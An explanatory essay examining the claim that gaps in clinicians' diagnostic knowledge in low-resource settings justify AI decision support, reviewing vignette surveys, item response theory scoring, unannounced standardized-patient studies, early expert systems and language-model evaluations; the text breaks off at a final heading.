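# Doctors' limited diagnostic knowledge in under-resourced areas as a reason for AI decision support

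## The argument and the terms it uses

Clinical decision support is software that advises the person treating a patient on diagnosis or treatment and leaves the decision to that person. One common argument for it is that many doctors in under-resourced areas have limited diagnostic knowledge. Under-resourced areas are regions short of trained staff, medical tests, drugs or specialists, usually in low- and middle-income countries or their rural parts. Tests of doctors in parts of Africa, India and China show that many miss common diseases, and that knowledge varies widely from one doctor to the next. A search engine could supply some of the knowledge they lack, and so could a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, like the models behind ChatGPT.

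The idea is easy to like, but it packs several claims together, and each could be true or false whatever happens to the others. ("Clinician" here covers anyone who diagnoses and treats patients, with or without a medical degree.)

1. Clinicians in under-resourced areas often lack the knowledge to diagnose their patients.
2. That lack causes much of the misdiagnosis, more than missing tests, short visits or weak incentives do.
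3. The tool's answers are right for these patients, given the diseases, drugs and guidelines of the place.
4. These clinicians can get the right answer out of the tool and can reject its errors.
5. Better decisions then leave patients healthier.

Researchers test what clinicians know with vignettes, which are hypothetical patient cases. The clinician says what they would ask, examine, diagnose and prescribe, and the researcher scores the answers. The clinician doesn't face a queue or drug shortages during the test, so a poor score is fairly direct evidence of missing knowledge.

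It is harder to tell whether missing knowledge causes the misdiagnosis. A clinician may know the right questions but skip them because forty patients are waiting or because nobody checks. To study this, researchers use standardized patients, trained actors who visit a clinic unannounced with a scripted illness and record what the clinician does. They compare these visits with vignettes, in which clinicians describe how they would handle a hypothetical case. The difference between the care a clinician describes and the care the same clinician gives is called the know-do gap. A wide gap weakens the argument, since software that supplies knowledge does little for someone who already has it and doesn't use it, except perhaps as a reminder.

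Researchers test the tool's correctness by giving a model cases and comparing its answers with those of experts. The source of the cases matters a lot, because a model can do very well on the United States medical licensing examination and still give poor advice about a feverish child in a clinic with no laboratory. *IyàwóBench* (2026) tests language models on fever without an obvious cause in Nigerian primary care. Its developers built it because they found no validated test that reflected local diseases, clinics and guidelines.

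Experiments on AI decision support typically give the tool to one group of clinicians but not another, and both groups work through the same cases. Some experiments plant errors in the advice to test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. It compared physicians who saw erroneous recommendations with physicians who saw error-free ones, all of whom had 20 hours of training in AI. Skill loss, a decline in a clinician's own ability after a period of relying on a tool, happens more slowly, so a one-day experiment can't detect it. Records from clinics that already use a tool can help show whether clinicians read its advice on an ordinary working day.

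Only trials with real patients can test the claim that AI decision support improves health. They are also the most demanding studies to run, because deaths and hospital admissions are rare in primary care, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) noted in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, their report of such a trial in Kenya.

### Who does the diagnosing

Agweyu and colleagues report in their introduction that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, averages 3.9. That is one doctor for roughly 3,300 people in sub-Saharan Africa and one for about 260 in the OECD. Rural areas have fewer doctors per person than the average because health workers tend to concentrate in cities, according to a World Bank note to the data behind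 Our World in Data's *Physicians (per 1,000 people)* (2026).

People who make this argument often confuse a shortage of doctors with a lack of knowledge among doctors. The shortage matters here mainly because it leaves the work to people who have less training and no senior colleague to ask.

In Kenya and many other countries, clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma in clinical medicine, do much of the diagnosis and treatment. Nurses also diagnose and treat patients, and they advise less senior staff. Community health workers have narrower training and are often the first person a patient sees. Rwanda has about 60,000 of them, with a government list of 14 areas of work, according to Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*. Informal providers, who have no formal medical training, see three out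 of every four primary care patients in rural India, according to Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) in *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*.

Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from conditions that healthcare can treat occur among people who had already reached the health system. They conclude that the quality of care is a problem as well as its availability. That seems right, but bad care can result from drug shortages as well as gaps in knowledge, so the figure alone can't establish the claim about doctors' knowledge.

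The argument usually refers to doctors, but much of the evidence comes from other health workers. The Kenyan trial randomized 103 clinical officers, and the questions in the Rwandan study came from community health workers. Some studies do test doctors, including a randomized trial with 58 licensed physicians led from LUMS, a university in Lahore. But some of the doctors studied differ greatly from those in rural clinics. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 Chinese gastroenterologists with a median of 18.5 years in the specialty. A Kenyan clinical officer is probably more like a lone doctor in a poor district than these specialists are, despite the different qualification.

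It isn't clear which way this mismatch biases the conclusions, because a clinician with less training has more to gain from a correct answer but is also less able to spot a wrong one.

### Search engines and language models

A search engine takes a few words and returns a list of pages. The clinician has to choose the words, pick a page, judge whether the source is reliable, and work out how it applies to the patient. This is hardest for clinicians with limited diagnostic knowledge. For example, a clinician who has never considered typhoid has to search for "fever" and "stomach pain" instead of the disease itself, and then sort through pages on dozens of illnesses.

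A language model takes a clinician's description of a case and usually returns a short list of possible diagnoses, often with a treatment. Yang and colleagues compared how long models and gastroenterologists took on 67 difficult cases. The models averaged 0.19 minutes per case, not counting the time a person would spend typing and reading. The gastroenterologists took an estimated 3.9 minutes without help and 8.7 minutes with help, such as a search engine, a literature database or a colleague. Yang and colleagues also count it as an advantage that models depend less on the user's clinical experience.

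That advantage applies to finding an answer, but checking it takes at least as much knowledge as before, since a fluent paragraph carries fewer clues to its reliability than a web page with a named publisher. In the same study, the models invented details in 685 of 1,876 responses, with rates from 21% to 63% depending on the model. The invented details did not reliably accompany wrong diagnoses, so they are a poor warning of error. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and have all since been superseded. Neither kind of tool can use a clinical sign that the clinician failed to notice or write down.

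Some search engines now include a language model, and Yang and colleagues barred their physicians from using those. A clinician who searches today may well be reading a model's answer, so older comparisons with plain search engines describe a choice that is becoming less common.

### Programs from the 1980s onward

People made the same argument forty years ago about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from specialists. Trappl argued in the 1980s paper *Expert Systems for Developing Countries* that the main problem in health care was distributing existing knowledge. His group in Vienna was writing a program for village health workers in northern Ethiopia, where a colleague had spent two months in a clinic. Over three weeks there, diarrhoea, worms, eye disease, skin disease and malaria made up 54% of the cases, so a program covering only a few conditions could in principle help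 with much of the daily work. The group never field-tested the program because the funding stopped in 1987.

Tropicaid, which a French team built at the request of the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, got further. Auvert and colleagues described it in *A Hand-Held System Usable by Rural Health Workers for Medical Decision-Making* (1985) and gave a fuller account in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Medical Expert Systems* (1986), edited by Vasko and Mentalecheta. The fuller account has an opening that could appear in a paper today. It describes staff in rural dispensaries who had six months to two years of training, worked far from anyone more competent, and tended to leave for better pay.

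The device weighed 1.5 kg and ran for 20 hours on solar-charged batteries. The health worker answered a series of questions, mostly with yes, no or don't know, and each answer determined which of the 412 questions came next. The program then gave one of 210 diagnoses, which took about 30 seconds in simple cases, and suggested drugs and doses.

About 50 doctors and paramedical workers tried Tropicaid in Chad in spring 1984. They found it easy, fast and very useful, and one Chadian paramedic used it in a consultation after half an hour's introduction. The trial was meant to gauge acceptability, so it is evidence that health workers could operate Tropicaid, but it did not measure whether the diagnoses were right or the patients better off. The team acknowledged that the fixed chain of questions took no account of season or region, sometimes called for things beyond the user's training, and gave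 no reasons for its conclusions. For the second version they added settings for the user's level of knowledge, the tests and drugs available, and the local pattern of disease. They also warned that a decision aid is of little use to someone without the training to record signs and symptoms properly and to understand the replies. This is still the main worry about whether clinicians can use such tools.

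In *Medical AI systems as appropriate technology for developing countries*, King and Beck (1990) surveyed the field and argued for such systems, joking that an expert system "does not wish for the bright lights" and asks for no payment. They were puzzled to find so few projects. The objections they collected included the cost of hardware, unreliable electricity, and the view that villages without clean water have better uses for the money. They themselves criticised SYMPMED, an Indian program that went straight from symptoms to a prescription or a referral, because without a diagnosis its users would learn nothing from it and come to depend on it.

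When researchers evaluated such programs, the results were modest. Byass (1990), in *Microcomputer support for health care delivery in the Gambia*, built a solar-powered decision aid for rural health centres and judged the approach worth pursuing, but conceded that major health benefits were unproven. Doukidis, Cornford and Forster (1994), in *Medical expert systems for developing countries*, tested a program for tropical diseases with a clinical officer in an outpatient clinic. The officer spent longer with patients and drew out more symptoms at the start, as a checklist might also prompt someone to do. But the officer and a doctor disagreed more when the computer was in use (24% per patient, against 14% in normal practice), though the study was small and the percentages may not mean much. The researchers suspected that paper aids might be enough. This remains a good challenge to the argument,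 because even if clinicians lack knowledge that a tool supplies, a printed guideline could supply some of it for far less money.

The idea persisted despite this. In 1996 Mkusa's paper on Tanzania, *Using Expert Systems to Support and Expand Health Delivery Structures*, described it as a common claim. The longest-lasting programs based on it had a narrow scope. *Large-scale implementation of electronic Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (eIMCI)* describes a tablet program that the Swiss charity Terre des hommes developed and deployed in Burkina Faso from 2010. It takes clinicians question by question through the standard guidelines for sick children under five, then lists the possible classifications and treatments. In October 2021 researchers at a Tanzanian district hospital began recruiting patients to test a broader diagnostic program for mid-level staff. The protocol, *Investigating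 the Potential for Clinical Decision Support in Sub-Saharan Africa With AFYA*, gives the shortage of qualified health workers as a reason.

### Who makes the argument now

Language models avoid some of the problems that held back older programs. Agweyu and colleagues attribute the limited effect of rule-based tools to rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with clinic routine, and point out that a language model can work from ordinary notes. They also caution that these models learn mostly from rich countries' data, which raises doubt about whether their answers suit patients in under-resourced areas.

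Si and colleagues tested the Chinese chatbot ERNIE Bot with simulated patients and think it could close gaps in care "by empowering less qualified healthcare providers in developing settings". They compare its results with earlier studies in which primary care providers in countries such as China, India and Kenya diagnosed simulated patients correctly in 12–52% of visits. Those percentages reflect providers' effort in the clinic as well as their knowledge. Yang and colleagues write of models "compensating for the knowledge limitations of physicians", though they mean specialists facing difficult cases. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis*, found that even the cheapest models did better than routine ward diagnoses, and concluded that affordable decision support in resource-constrained places deserves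 serious consideration.

Economists make a version of the case based on cost. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) start from the possibility that models could improve providers' decisions without much new infrastructure, although after their study they did not think such support was yet a public health priority. PATH, a global health organisation whose staff helped write both the Kenyan and the Rwandan studies, sees AI decision support as a way to bring good advice to places with few staff and little equipment. Its *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) also lists risks, including language bias and advice that conflicts with local guidelines.

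Most of these statements rely on evidence that models answer questions well. Rutunda and colleagues found that models outscored Rwandan doctors and nurses on community health workers' questions, but they cautioned that health workers might not follow the advice, in which case good answers would not help patients.

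## Tests of doctors' knowledge on hypothetical cases

Most of the evidence on gaps in clinicians' knowledge comes from vignettes, or hypothetical cases. *Strained Mercy* (Das and Hammer, 2004) used them to test 205 clinicians in seven neighbourhoods of Delhi, and the large surveys in India and Africa since then have used much the same method.

### How a vignette interview runs

Two interviewers visit the clinic. One plays the patient, or the mother if the patient is a baby. The other writes down what the clinician does and supplies facts a patient wouldn't know, such as the result of a blood test. In the diarrhoea case, the interviewers first explain that a mother has brought in her eight-month-old son, and that she will agree to any test or medicine and come back if necessary. The "mother" then says that he has had diarrhoea for two days and she doesn't know what to do. The clinician then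 proceeds as with any other patient. Every question has a fixed answer, so every clinician who asks about blood in the stool hears the same reply.

Das and Hammer included the promise that the mother will cooperate because they wanted a measure of knowledge that didn't depend on the doctor's guesses about the patient. A doctor may prescribe differently for someone who seems unlikely to return.

Das and Hammer used five cases, each of which can reveal a different mistake. The baby needs oral rehydration (water with salt and sugar) and no antibiotics. A man with a viral sore throat needs rest, so his case shows which clinicians overmedicate. A man with tuberculosis needs a sputum test or chest X-ray, then the right drugs or a referral. A young woman with depression needs counselling. A pregnant woman with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, needs to go to hospital at once. Three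 panels of doctors, two South Asian and one from Johns Hopkins, an American university, judged the treatments. The panels worked independently and hardly disagreed, because the cases were so straightforward.

Clinicians still did badly on the hypothetical cases. The average clinician had a less than 30% chance of treating the baby properly, and even the best had a less than 60% chance. For tuberculosis, the chance of proper treatment or referral was about 90% among the best clinicians, 70% for the average one and under 50% for the weakest. For pre-eclampsia, which can kill a pregnant woman, it was 55% for the average clinician and never above 80%.

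Researchers have since adapted the interview to other purposes. *Characterizing health care provider knowledge*, a study of HIV services in Kenya, Rwanda, South Africa and Zambia, used paper vignettes, and each clinician answered only the one about their own area of work, such as HIV testing or the care of pregnant women with HIV.

### From answers to a competence score

Some useful questions in a clinical interview are routine, and others occur only to a good clinician. Das and Hammer therefore scored interviews using item response theory instead of simply counting the useful questions asked. They borrowed the method from educational testing, where examiners use it to score pupils on questions of unequal difficulty. *Which doctor?* (2004) sets out the method, which has the advantage of scoring the clinicians and checking how well each question works in the same calculation. In Delhi, Das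 and Hammer used 79 items, mostly history questions and examinations.

The version with three parameters per item, which University of Debrecen's *Item response theory* credits to Birnbaum (1968), gives the probability P that a particular clinician gets a particular item right:

P = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here θ (theta) is the clinician's competence, which the researcher wants to measure. The other letters describe the item. Difficulty, β (beta), is the level of competence at which a clinician has an even chance of getting the item right, if guessing plays no part. Discrimination, α (alpha), sets how sharply the probability of a right answer rises around that level. Guessing, γ (gamma), is the chance that someone who knows nothing gets the item right. The guessing parameter makes most sense for multiple-choice tests, but in a vignette it could cover a question that clinicians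 ask every patient out of habit. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a simpler model that keeps only competence and difficulty and gives every item the same discrimination.

Suppose the diarrhoea case has only two items, with no guessing. Asking about blood in the stool is easy and discriminates moderately (β = −1, α = 1). Pinching the skin to check for dehydration is harder and discriminates sharply (β = 1, α = 2). These values are invented for the example. For a clinician with θ = 0, the chance of asking about blood is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 0.73, and the chance of checking the skin is 1 / (1 + e^2), or 0.12. The last column gives the chance that a clinician asks about blood but doesn't check the skin, which is the chance of asking multiplied by the chance of not checking.

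| Competence θ | Asks about blood | Checks the skin | Asks about blood but doesn't check the skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

A clinician near θ = 0 is the most likely to produce this pattern, so the score is about 0 (more exactly, about 0.05). A clinician who checked the skin but forgot to ask about blood would score about 1.1. A plain count would give both clinicians one out of two. With 79 items the calculation is the same but longer, and a computer estimates the items' parameters and the clinicians' scores together.

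Researchers then set the scale so that the average clinician scores 0 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. Each score is therefore relative to the other clinicians in that survey. A clinician who scores 0 in Delhi may know more or less than one who scores 0 in Niger, so I would put more weight on the percentage of cases clinicians got right than on the scores.

The method is also worse at ranking weak clinicians than good ones, because an item only separates people whose competence is near its difficulty. In the table, the skin check hardly distinguishes a clinician at −1 from one at 0, but it separates 0 from 1 very well. Although Das and Hammer included some very easy questions, their margins of error were still much wider at the bottom of the scale. One item was no help because virtually nobody asked to check the breathing rate of the patients with a cough. Das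 and Hammer planned to add prompted questions to learn more about weak clinicians, the group that supporters of decision support most want to help.

### The survey of 11 African countries

*The medical competence of health care providers in sub-Saharan Africa* (Daniels, Yi Chang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the largest set of these interviews so far, covering 16,127 clinicians at 8,872 health facilities. The data come from surveys that the World Bank ran between 2013 and 2019. Survey teams picked facilities at random from each health ministry's list, then interviewed up to ten people per facility who routinely saw outpatients. The interviewees included doctors, nurses and less qualified staff, with clinical officers counted as doctors.

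Each clinician worked through up to seven cases: childhood diarrhoea with dehydration, childhood pneumonia, childhood malaria with anaemia, tuberculosis, diabetes, a newborn who isn't breathing properly, and heavy bleeding after birth. Daniels and colleagues calculated the competence score only from the clinician's history questions and examinations, so that they could check whether it predicted the diagnosis and treatment the clinician then gave. The score was a moderate predictor of both. Clinicians who scored one standard deviation higher were right about 10 percentage points more often on each.

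On average, clinicians diagnosed 60% of the cases correctly and chose the right treatment in 35%. The weakest 15% treated at most one case in five correctly, and the top 5% treated three in five correctly. The seven conditions are common and make up a large part of the region's disease burden, so trick questions are unlikely to explain these scores. I think the results establish the first claim in the argument, at least for the countries surveyed.

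Clinicians diagnosed 60% of cases correctly but treated only 35% correctly, so in at least a quarter of cases they named the right disease and got the treatment wrong. In those cases, they could look up the disease by name in a search engine or a printed guideline, and wouldn't need a language model to diagnose it. The harder problem is the 40% of cases in which they got the diagnosis wrong, because they wouldn't know what to look up.

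Some of the shortfall also depends on how strict the marking is. *An Analysis of Clinical Knowledge, Absenteeism, and Availability of Resources* (Di Giorgio, Evans and colleagues, 2020) used the same survey programme for a mostly overlapping list of ten countries, and found that clinicians diagnosed 64% of cases correctly and treated 45% correctly. It marked answers against the least demanding elements that the countries' own protocols had in common, whereas Daniels and colleagues applied international best practice. The different mix of countries may also explain part of the ten-point difference in treatment. Either way, most treatments were wrong. Only 27% of clinicians both diagnosed and treated diarrhoea and pneumonia correctly, two of the main causes of death in children under five.

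Di Giorgio and colleagues also compared missing knowledge with other obstacles to good care. Interviewers inspected the drugs and equipment at each facility, then returned unannounced and found 70% of the staff who were due to work that day. The chance that a facility had the necessary supplies, and someone present who knew enough, to give mothers and young children care of a minimum standard was only 14%. On average, poor knowledge limited care more than missing drugs or absent staff did, although this varied a lot between countries. That supports the second claim in the argument, that missing knowledge causes much of the misdiagnosis. But the calculation assumes that clinicians do for patients what they describe in a vignette, so it leaves out the know-do gap.

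### Who scored well and who scored badly

Daniels and colleagues found that differences between countries, between doctors and nurses, and between remote villages and other places explain little of the problem of limited diagnostic knowledge.

The median clinician could treat 40% of the cases correctly in Malawi, Kenya and Tanzania, and 30% in Niger, Nigeria, Sierra Leone and Uganda. But 81% of the variation in competence was within countries. Nigeria had the second-lowest median of the 11 countries, yet its best 1% of clinicians did better than the best 1% in every other country except Malawi. Every country had clinicians in both the top and bottom tenths of the whole sample.

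Job titles were also a weak guide to competence. Doctors had the highest median score in every country, but about a quarter of doctors were less competent than the average nurse in the same country, and almost a third of nurses were more competent than the average doctor. When Daniels and colleagues compared people of the same age and education, in the same country and the same kind of facility, doctors' rate of correct diagnosis was only about two percentage points higher than nurses'. This understates the total difference, because the comparison controls for education, which accounts for some of the doctors' advantage. Doctors' scores also varied widely between countries. Only 17% of doctors in Niger scored above the median Kenyan nurse, compared with 90% in Malawi.

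Rural clinicians did slightly better than urban ones in the raw comparison, but the difference mostly disappeared after Daniels and colleagues adjusted for country. This doesn't fit the common view of rural doctors as ill-informed.

Together, job title, age, education and type of facility explained 11.7% of the variation in competence. Adding the country raised this to 30.4%, which left about 70% unexplained.

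Some of that 70% is probably noise, because seven cases give only a rough estimate of what someone knows, and job titles can't predict random error in the scores. The true differences between clinicians must therefore be somewhat smaller than the differences in their scores, and qualifications somewhat more informative. I doubt this matters much, because the scores did predict which clinicians went on to diagnose and treat the cases correctly.

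Das and Hammer had found a similar pattern on a small scale in Delhi, where neighbourhood, qualifications and public or private employment explained 43% of the variation, much more than 11.7% but still less than half. Doctors with an MBBS, India's standard medical degree, scored almost half a standard deviation lower in poor neighbourhoods than in rich ones. In poor neighbourhoods, 79% of clinicians were private practitioners without the degree, against 31% in rich neighbourhoods.

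### How slowly new graduates raise the average

Daniels and colleagues compared clinicians of different ages and found that a clinician ten years younger scored 0.04 standard deviations higher on average. This small difference suggests that the retirement of older clinicians won't solve the problem of limited diagnostic knowledge, even if training has improved.

Each standard deviation corresponds to about 10 percentage points of correct treatment. At 0.04 standard deviations per decade, gaining one standard deviation would take 25 decades. Correct treatment would therefore need 250 years to rise from 35% to 45%.

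The figure is too uncertain to serve as a forecast. The 95% confidence interval on the age difference runs from 0.02 to 0.06, which implies about 170 to 500 years. Daniels and colleagues also found almost no difference between younger and older clinicians in the share of cases they treated correctly, so the gain could be slower still. Results also varied widely between countries. In Niger, younger clinicians were so much better that a gain of one standard deviation would take only 32 years. In Malawi, Tanzania and Kenya, they were worse than their older colleagues, so waiting for them to replace those colleagues would bring no improvement.

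Comparing age groups does not isolate the effect of training, because younger clinicians may have been better trained but older ones have had more practice. If practice makes clinicians better, training could be improving much faster than the comparison suggests. Daniels and colleagues think clinicians are more likely to get worse with time, citing a review which found that doctors with more years in practice tend to know less and follow standards less closely. In that case, the younger group should be well ahead even if training had not changed. Since it is barely ahead, training may have got worse. Settling this would require testing the same clinicians twice, years apart, and no such data exist for these countries.

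People already in post will treat most patients for decades, which matters more for decision support than the exact number of years. Daniels and colleagues report that short courses for them haven't produced large-scale improvement. Software could in principle reach them faster than medical school reforms could, and this is probably the best reason from the vignette surveys for interest in it.

### Villages in India

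The largest Indian survey, *Two Indias* (Das, Daniels and colleagues, 2022), covered 1,519 villages in 19 states, where fieldworkers listed every clinician they could find between 2008 and 2010. The average village had 3.2 clinicians. Of those whose qualifications the team could establish, 68% were informal providers, 24% had degrees in traditional systems such as Ayurveda or homeopathy, and 8% had an MBBS. Only 11% of villages had an MBBS doctor.

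The team later tested clinicians with vignettes on tuberculosis, pre-eclampsia, and either diarrhoea or dysentery in a child. Clinicians in the southern states of Tamil Nadu and Kerala scored on average more than two standard deviations higher than those in the northern states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar. Informal providers in Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, who had no medical training, knew more than fully trained doctors in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh. In the villages of Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Himachal Pradesh, no clinician reached the national average for MBBS doctors.

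In India, differences between states accounted for 27% of the variation in clinicians' knowledge, while the clinician's own characteristics and the wealth of the district accounted for 8%. An MBBS was associated with knowledge 0.56 standard deviations higher across the country but hardly any higher within a state, although the village sample contained too few MBBS doctors to be sure of the within-state result. Das and colleagues found no significant link between age and knowledge, whereas younger clinicians in the African surveys knew very slightly more.

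Informal providers without training know much more in some states than in others, and Das and colleagues suspect medical education is the reason. In 2016 the six southern states had 152 of India's 412 medical colleges and four eastern states had 43, though each region has about a fifth of the population. That could explain the differences among doctors, but informal providers didn't go to medical college. They did know more in districts where public doctors knew more, even within a single state. They may learn from nearby doctors by seeing their prescriptions or working for them, but the survey can't show this.

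Das and colleagues found that a clinician slightly above the national average managed diarrhoea or dysentery correctly 85% of the time, tuberculosis 83% and pre-eclampsia 67%. These figures are much higher than those from Delhi. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the marking. Das and colleagues accepted a referral as correct and did not penalise unnecessary medicines, including antibiotics. In Delhi, giving an antibiotic to the baby with diarrhoea counted as a failure, and the average clinician's chance of success was under 30%. Any comparison of a model's score with doctors' scores therefore depends on which standard the doctors had to meet.

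The survey team completed vignettes with only 59.5% of the clinicians they had selected, mostly because they couldn't find the others again months later. Das and colleagues warn against reading too much into the results for this reason. If the missing clinicians knew more or less than the rest, the state averages could shift. The difference between north and south is so large that I expect it would remain, but smaller differences may not.

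The other weakness of these studies is their age. The fieldwork in India took place 16 to 18 years ago, when few people in rural areas had a smartphone. About half of the medical colleges open in 2016 had been founded since 2001, so many of their graduates had not started work by then. The surveys in Africa are newer, but the last was in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. None of these studies measures how much clinicians know now, or how many already look things up on their phones.

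Das and colleagues also collected data on workload, which help show whether clinicians would have time for a tool. The average clinician in these villages reported seeing 13 patients a day for 12 minutes each, or about two and a half hours with patients. Comparisons with direct observation suggest that even this is too high. Public doctors were busier, but only 38% of them reported more than six hours a day. A village clinician in India may well have a few minutes to type a case into a phone, unlike a doctor in a crowded outpatient clinic.

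### What the interviews leave out

Vignette surveys cover very few conditions. The African survey had seven and the Indian one four. All were common and serious, and each hypothetical patient had only one illness. That suits a test of whether clinicians can handle the basics, but a clinician who does well on it may struggle with a rarer disease, or with a diabetic patient who also has tuberculosis. Daniels and colleagues accept that the scores could change with the choice of conditions.

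The interviews also involve no real patient. A clinician who says "I would listen to the chest" is immediately told the correct finding. In a clinic they would have to hear it themselves, perhaps through a bad stethoscope while the child cries. The interviews therefore test whether clinicians know which signs to look for, but not whether they can recognise them.

For these reasons, researchers usually treat a vignette score as an upper limit on the care a patient could get. Di Giorgio and colleagues describe it as the best care a clinician could deliver with their present knowledge if drugs, equipment and motivation were no obstacle. I mostly agree, but clinicians in real clinics can sometimes ask a colleague or check a book, which the interview doesn't allow. Some may also forget to mention in an interview things they do by habit with patients. Still, studies that compare vignette scores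 with actual practice usually find that clinicians do worse in practice.

The averages also describe facilities more than patients, because Daniels and colleagues weighted their results to represent randomly chosen facilities and had no good data on how many patients each clinician sees. The typical patient may get somewhat better or worse care than these figures suggest, depending on whether the better or worse clinicians see more patients.

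### What uneven knowledge means for a tool

The surveys support the claim that many clinicians lack basic knowledge, but the problem is spread so unevenly that it is hard to decide who should get help. A health ministry that gave a tool only to nurses would miss the quarter of doctors who know less than the average nurse, and would give it to many nurses who know more than the average doctor. Choosing rural clinics in Africa would be little better than picking at random.

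Giving the tool to every clinician would add little cost, but whether it would be harmless depends on how good the tool is and how clinicians use its advice. Suppose a tool gives the right treatment in half of cases and clinicians always follow it. The weakest 15% of clinicians would go from at most 20% correct to 50%, but the top 5% would drop from about 60% to 50%, and their patients would be worse off. If the tool were right 90% of the time, all clinicians would improve. Clinicians who can tell good advice from bad would also benefit from the weaker tool.

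Alternatively, a ministry could test clinicians individually. Daniels and colleagues recommend this for other purposes, such as deciding on pay and sending the most competent clinicians to the busiest facilities. Visiting facilities was the largest expense in their surveys, so they suggest testing new graduates at their colleges to expand testing more cheaply. The same results could help identify who would benefit most from a decision-support tool, although the scores are least precise for the weakest clinicians.

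The competence score measures which questions clinicians ask and which examinations they make, and a decision support tool needs those answers and findings to give useful advice. Clinicians with low scores collect little information, so the people with the most to gain from advice would also give the tool the least to work with. In Delhi, for example, almost none of the clinicians tested thought to check the breathing rate of a patient with a cough, though a fast rate is one of the main signs of pneumonia. A program that asks its own questions, as the old expert systems did, could get around some of this, unlike one that only responds to what the clinician types in.

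## Unannounced test patients and what doctors do in practice

Vignettes show only what clinicians say they would do, so researchers also send standardized patients, who are actors visiting clinics unannounced. The size of the gap between what clinicians say and what they do, known as the know-do gap, bears on the claim that missing knowledge causes much of the misdiagnosis.

### How the visits work

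In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2022) prepared local volunteers to play patients with diabetes or angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) in rural Sichuan, in western China. They recruited 15 people who spoke the dialect, had the schooling and type of job the script called for, and had no friends or relatives at the clinics. Medical examinations ruled out anyone with a real illness that might confuse a doctor. The researchers chose ten volunteers and trained them for two weeks. The volunteers memorised a life story, an opening line ("Doctor, I've had chest pains recently") and fixed answers to questions a doctor might ask. They also had a plan for avoiding invasive tests.

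The clinicians had agreed that an actor might visit in the next six months. Each actor recorded the visit, met a researcher straight afterwards and filled in a questionnaire, which the researcher checked against the recording. If the clinician hadn't named a diagnosis, the actor asked for one. Clinicians in India often don't give a diagnosis. 61% of diagnoses were missing from the Indian visits pooled in *The Market for Healthcare in Low Income Countries* (Banerjee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023), so Indian studies mostly report whether the treatment was right.

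Medical records are a poor substitute for these visits. They are often incomplete, and they can't reveal a wrong diagnosis, because nobody knows what the patient really had. If a clinician mistakes a child's pneumonia for malaria and prescribes malaria drugs, the record will show appropriate treatment. With an actor, researchers know the correct diagnosis because they wrote the case. Every clinician also gets the same case, so those who attract sicker patients don't look worse. Researchers can learn more than records show by sitting in the consulting room, but clinicians tend to try harder when someone is watching. Clinicians rarely spot the actors, and suspected one in fewer than 2% of the visits that Banerjee and colleagues pooled.

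Actors can only play illnesses that have no visible signs, so the same few conditions keep coming up. For childhood illnesses, an actor plays a father who has left the sick child at home. Actors also usually visit only once, so a clinician who gives a cheap cough medicine and plans to reassess the patient a week later fails the test, although some doctors may reasonably work that way.

### How often clinicians get it right

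The cases test patients most often present are angina, asthma and a child's diarrhoea. A representative sample of clinicians in rural Madhya Pradesh, in central India, managed 42% of these cases correctly, according to a comparison in *The impact of training informal health care providers in India* (Das, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2016). Clinicians there with an MBBS managed 50.7% correctly. Village clinicians in China correctly managed 52–53% of the chest pain and diarrhoea cases. In Delhi, clinicians handled tuberculosis correctly in only 21% of visits.

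Rural Chinese clinicians were worse at diagnosis than at treatment. A clinician can handle a case properly without knowing what it is, for example by sending a man with chest pain to hospital. Meng and colleagues cite a study in Shaanxi province in which village doctors correctly diagnosed only 26% of actors pretending to have dysentery or angina. Meng and colleagues also cite a tuberculosis study in three provinces, where clinicians made the correct diagnosis in 38% of visits to township health centres and 28% of visits to the smaller village clinics.

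These figures depend on lenient marking, which mostly ignores unnecessary drugs. Banerjee and colleagues also applied a strict standard, under which the patient had to receive everything needed and nothing else. Fewer than 5% of visits at each Indian site met it, against 24% in China and 21% in Nairobi. They estimate that patients spent 70–85% of their money on care they didn't need, mostly because clinicians gave the wrong treatment rather than adding extras to the right one.

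The largest collection of visits for a single disease is about tuberculosis. In *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients*, Daniels, Kwan and colleagues (2019) pooled 3,086 visits in China, India, Kenya and South Africa. In 1,861 of them, the actor complained of a cough that had lasted two or three weeks, and mentioned fever and night sweats if asked. Clinicians passed if they ordered a chest X-ray or a sputum test.

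The pass rate ranged from 4% among informal providers in the Indian city of Patna to 90% in Chinese county hospitals, although the hospital figure comes from only 21 visits. In South African public clinics it was 84%, but the national guidelines also call for an HIV test, and clinicians ordered one in only 47% of visits. Across the four countries, 83% of the test patients left with medicine. In India this included steroids and fluoroquinolone antibiotics, both of which can mask tuberculosis and delay its diagnosis. Better-qualified clinicians did better on average, but Daniels and colleagues found good and bad clinicians in every group, much as the vignette surveys did.

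In the other 1,225 visits, all in India, the actor brought more information, such as an abnormal X-ray, a positive sputum test or a history of abandoned treatment. Clinicians responded strongly to these differences but hardly at all to which actor presented the case, so they were probably not treating every cough the same way out of habit.

### The gap between knowing and doing

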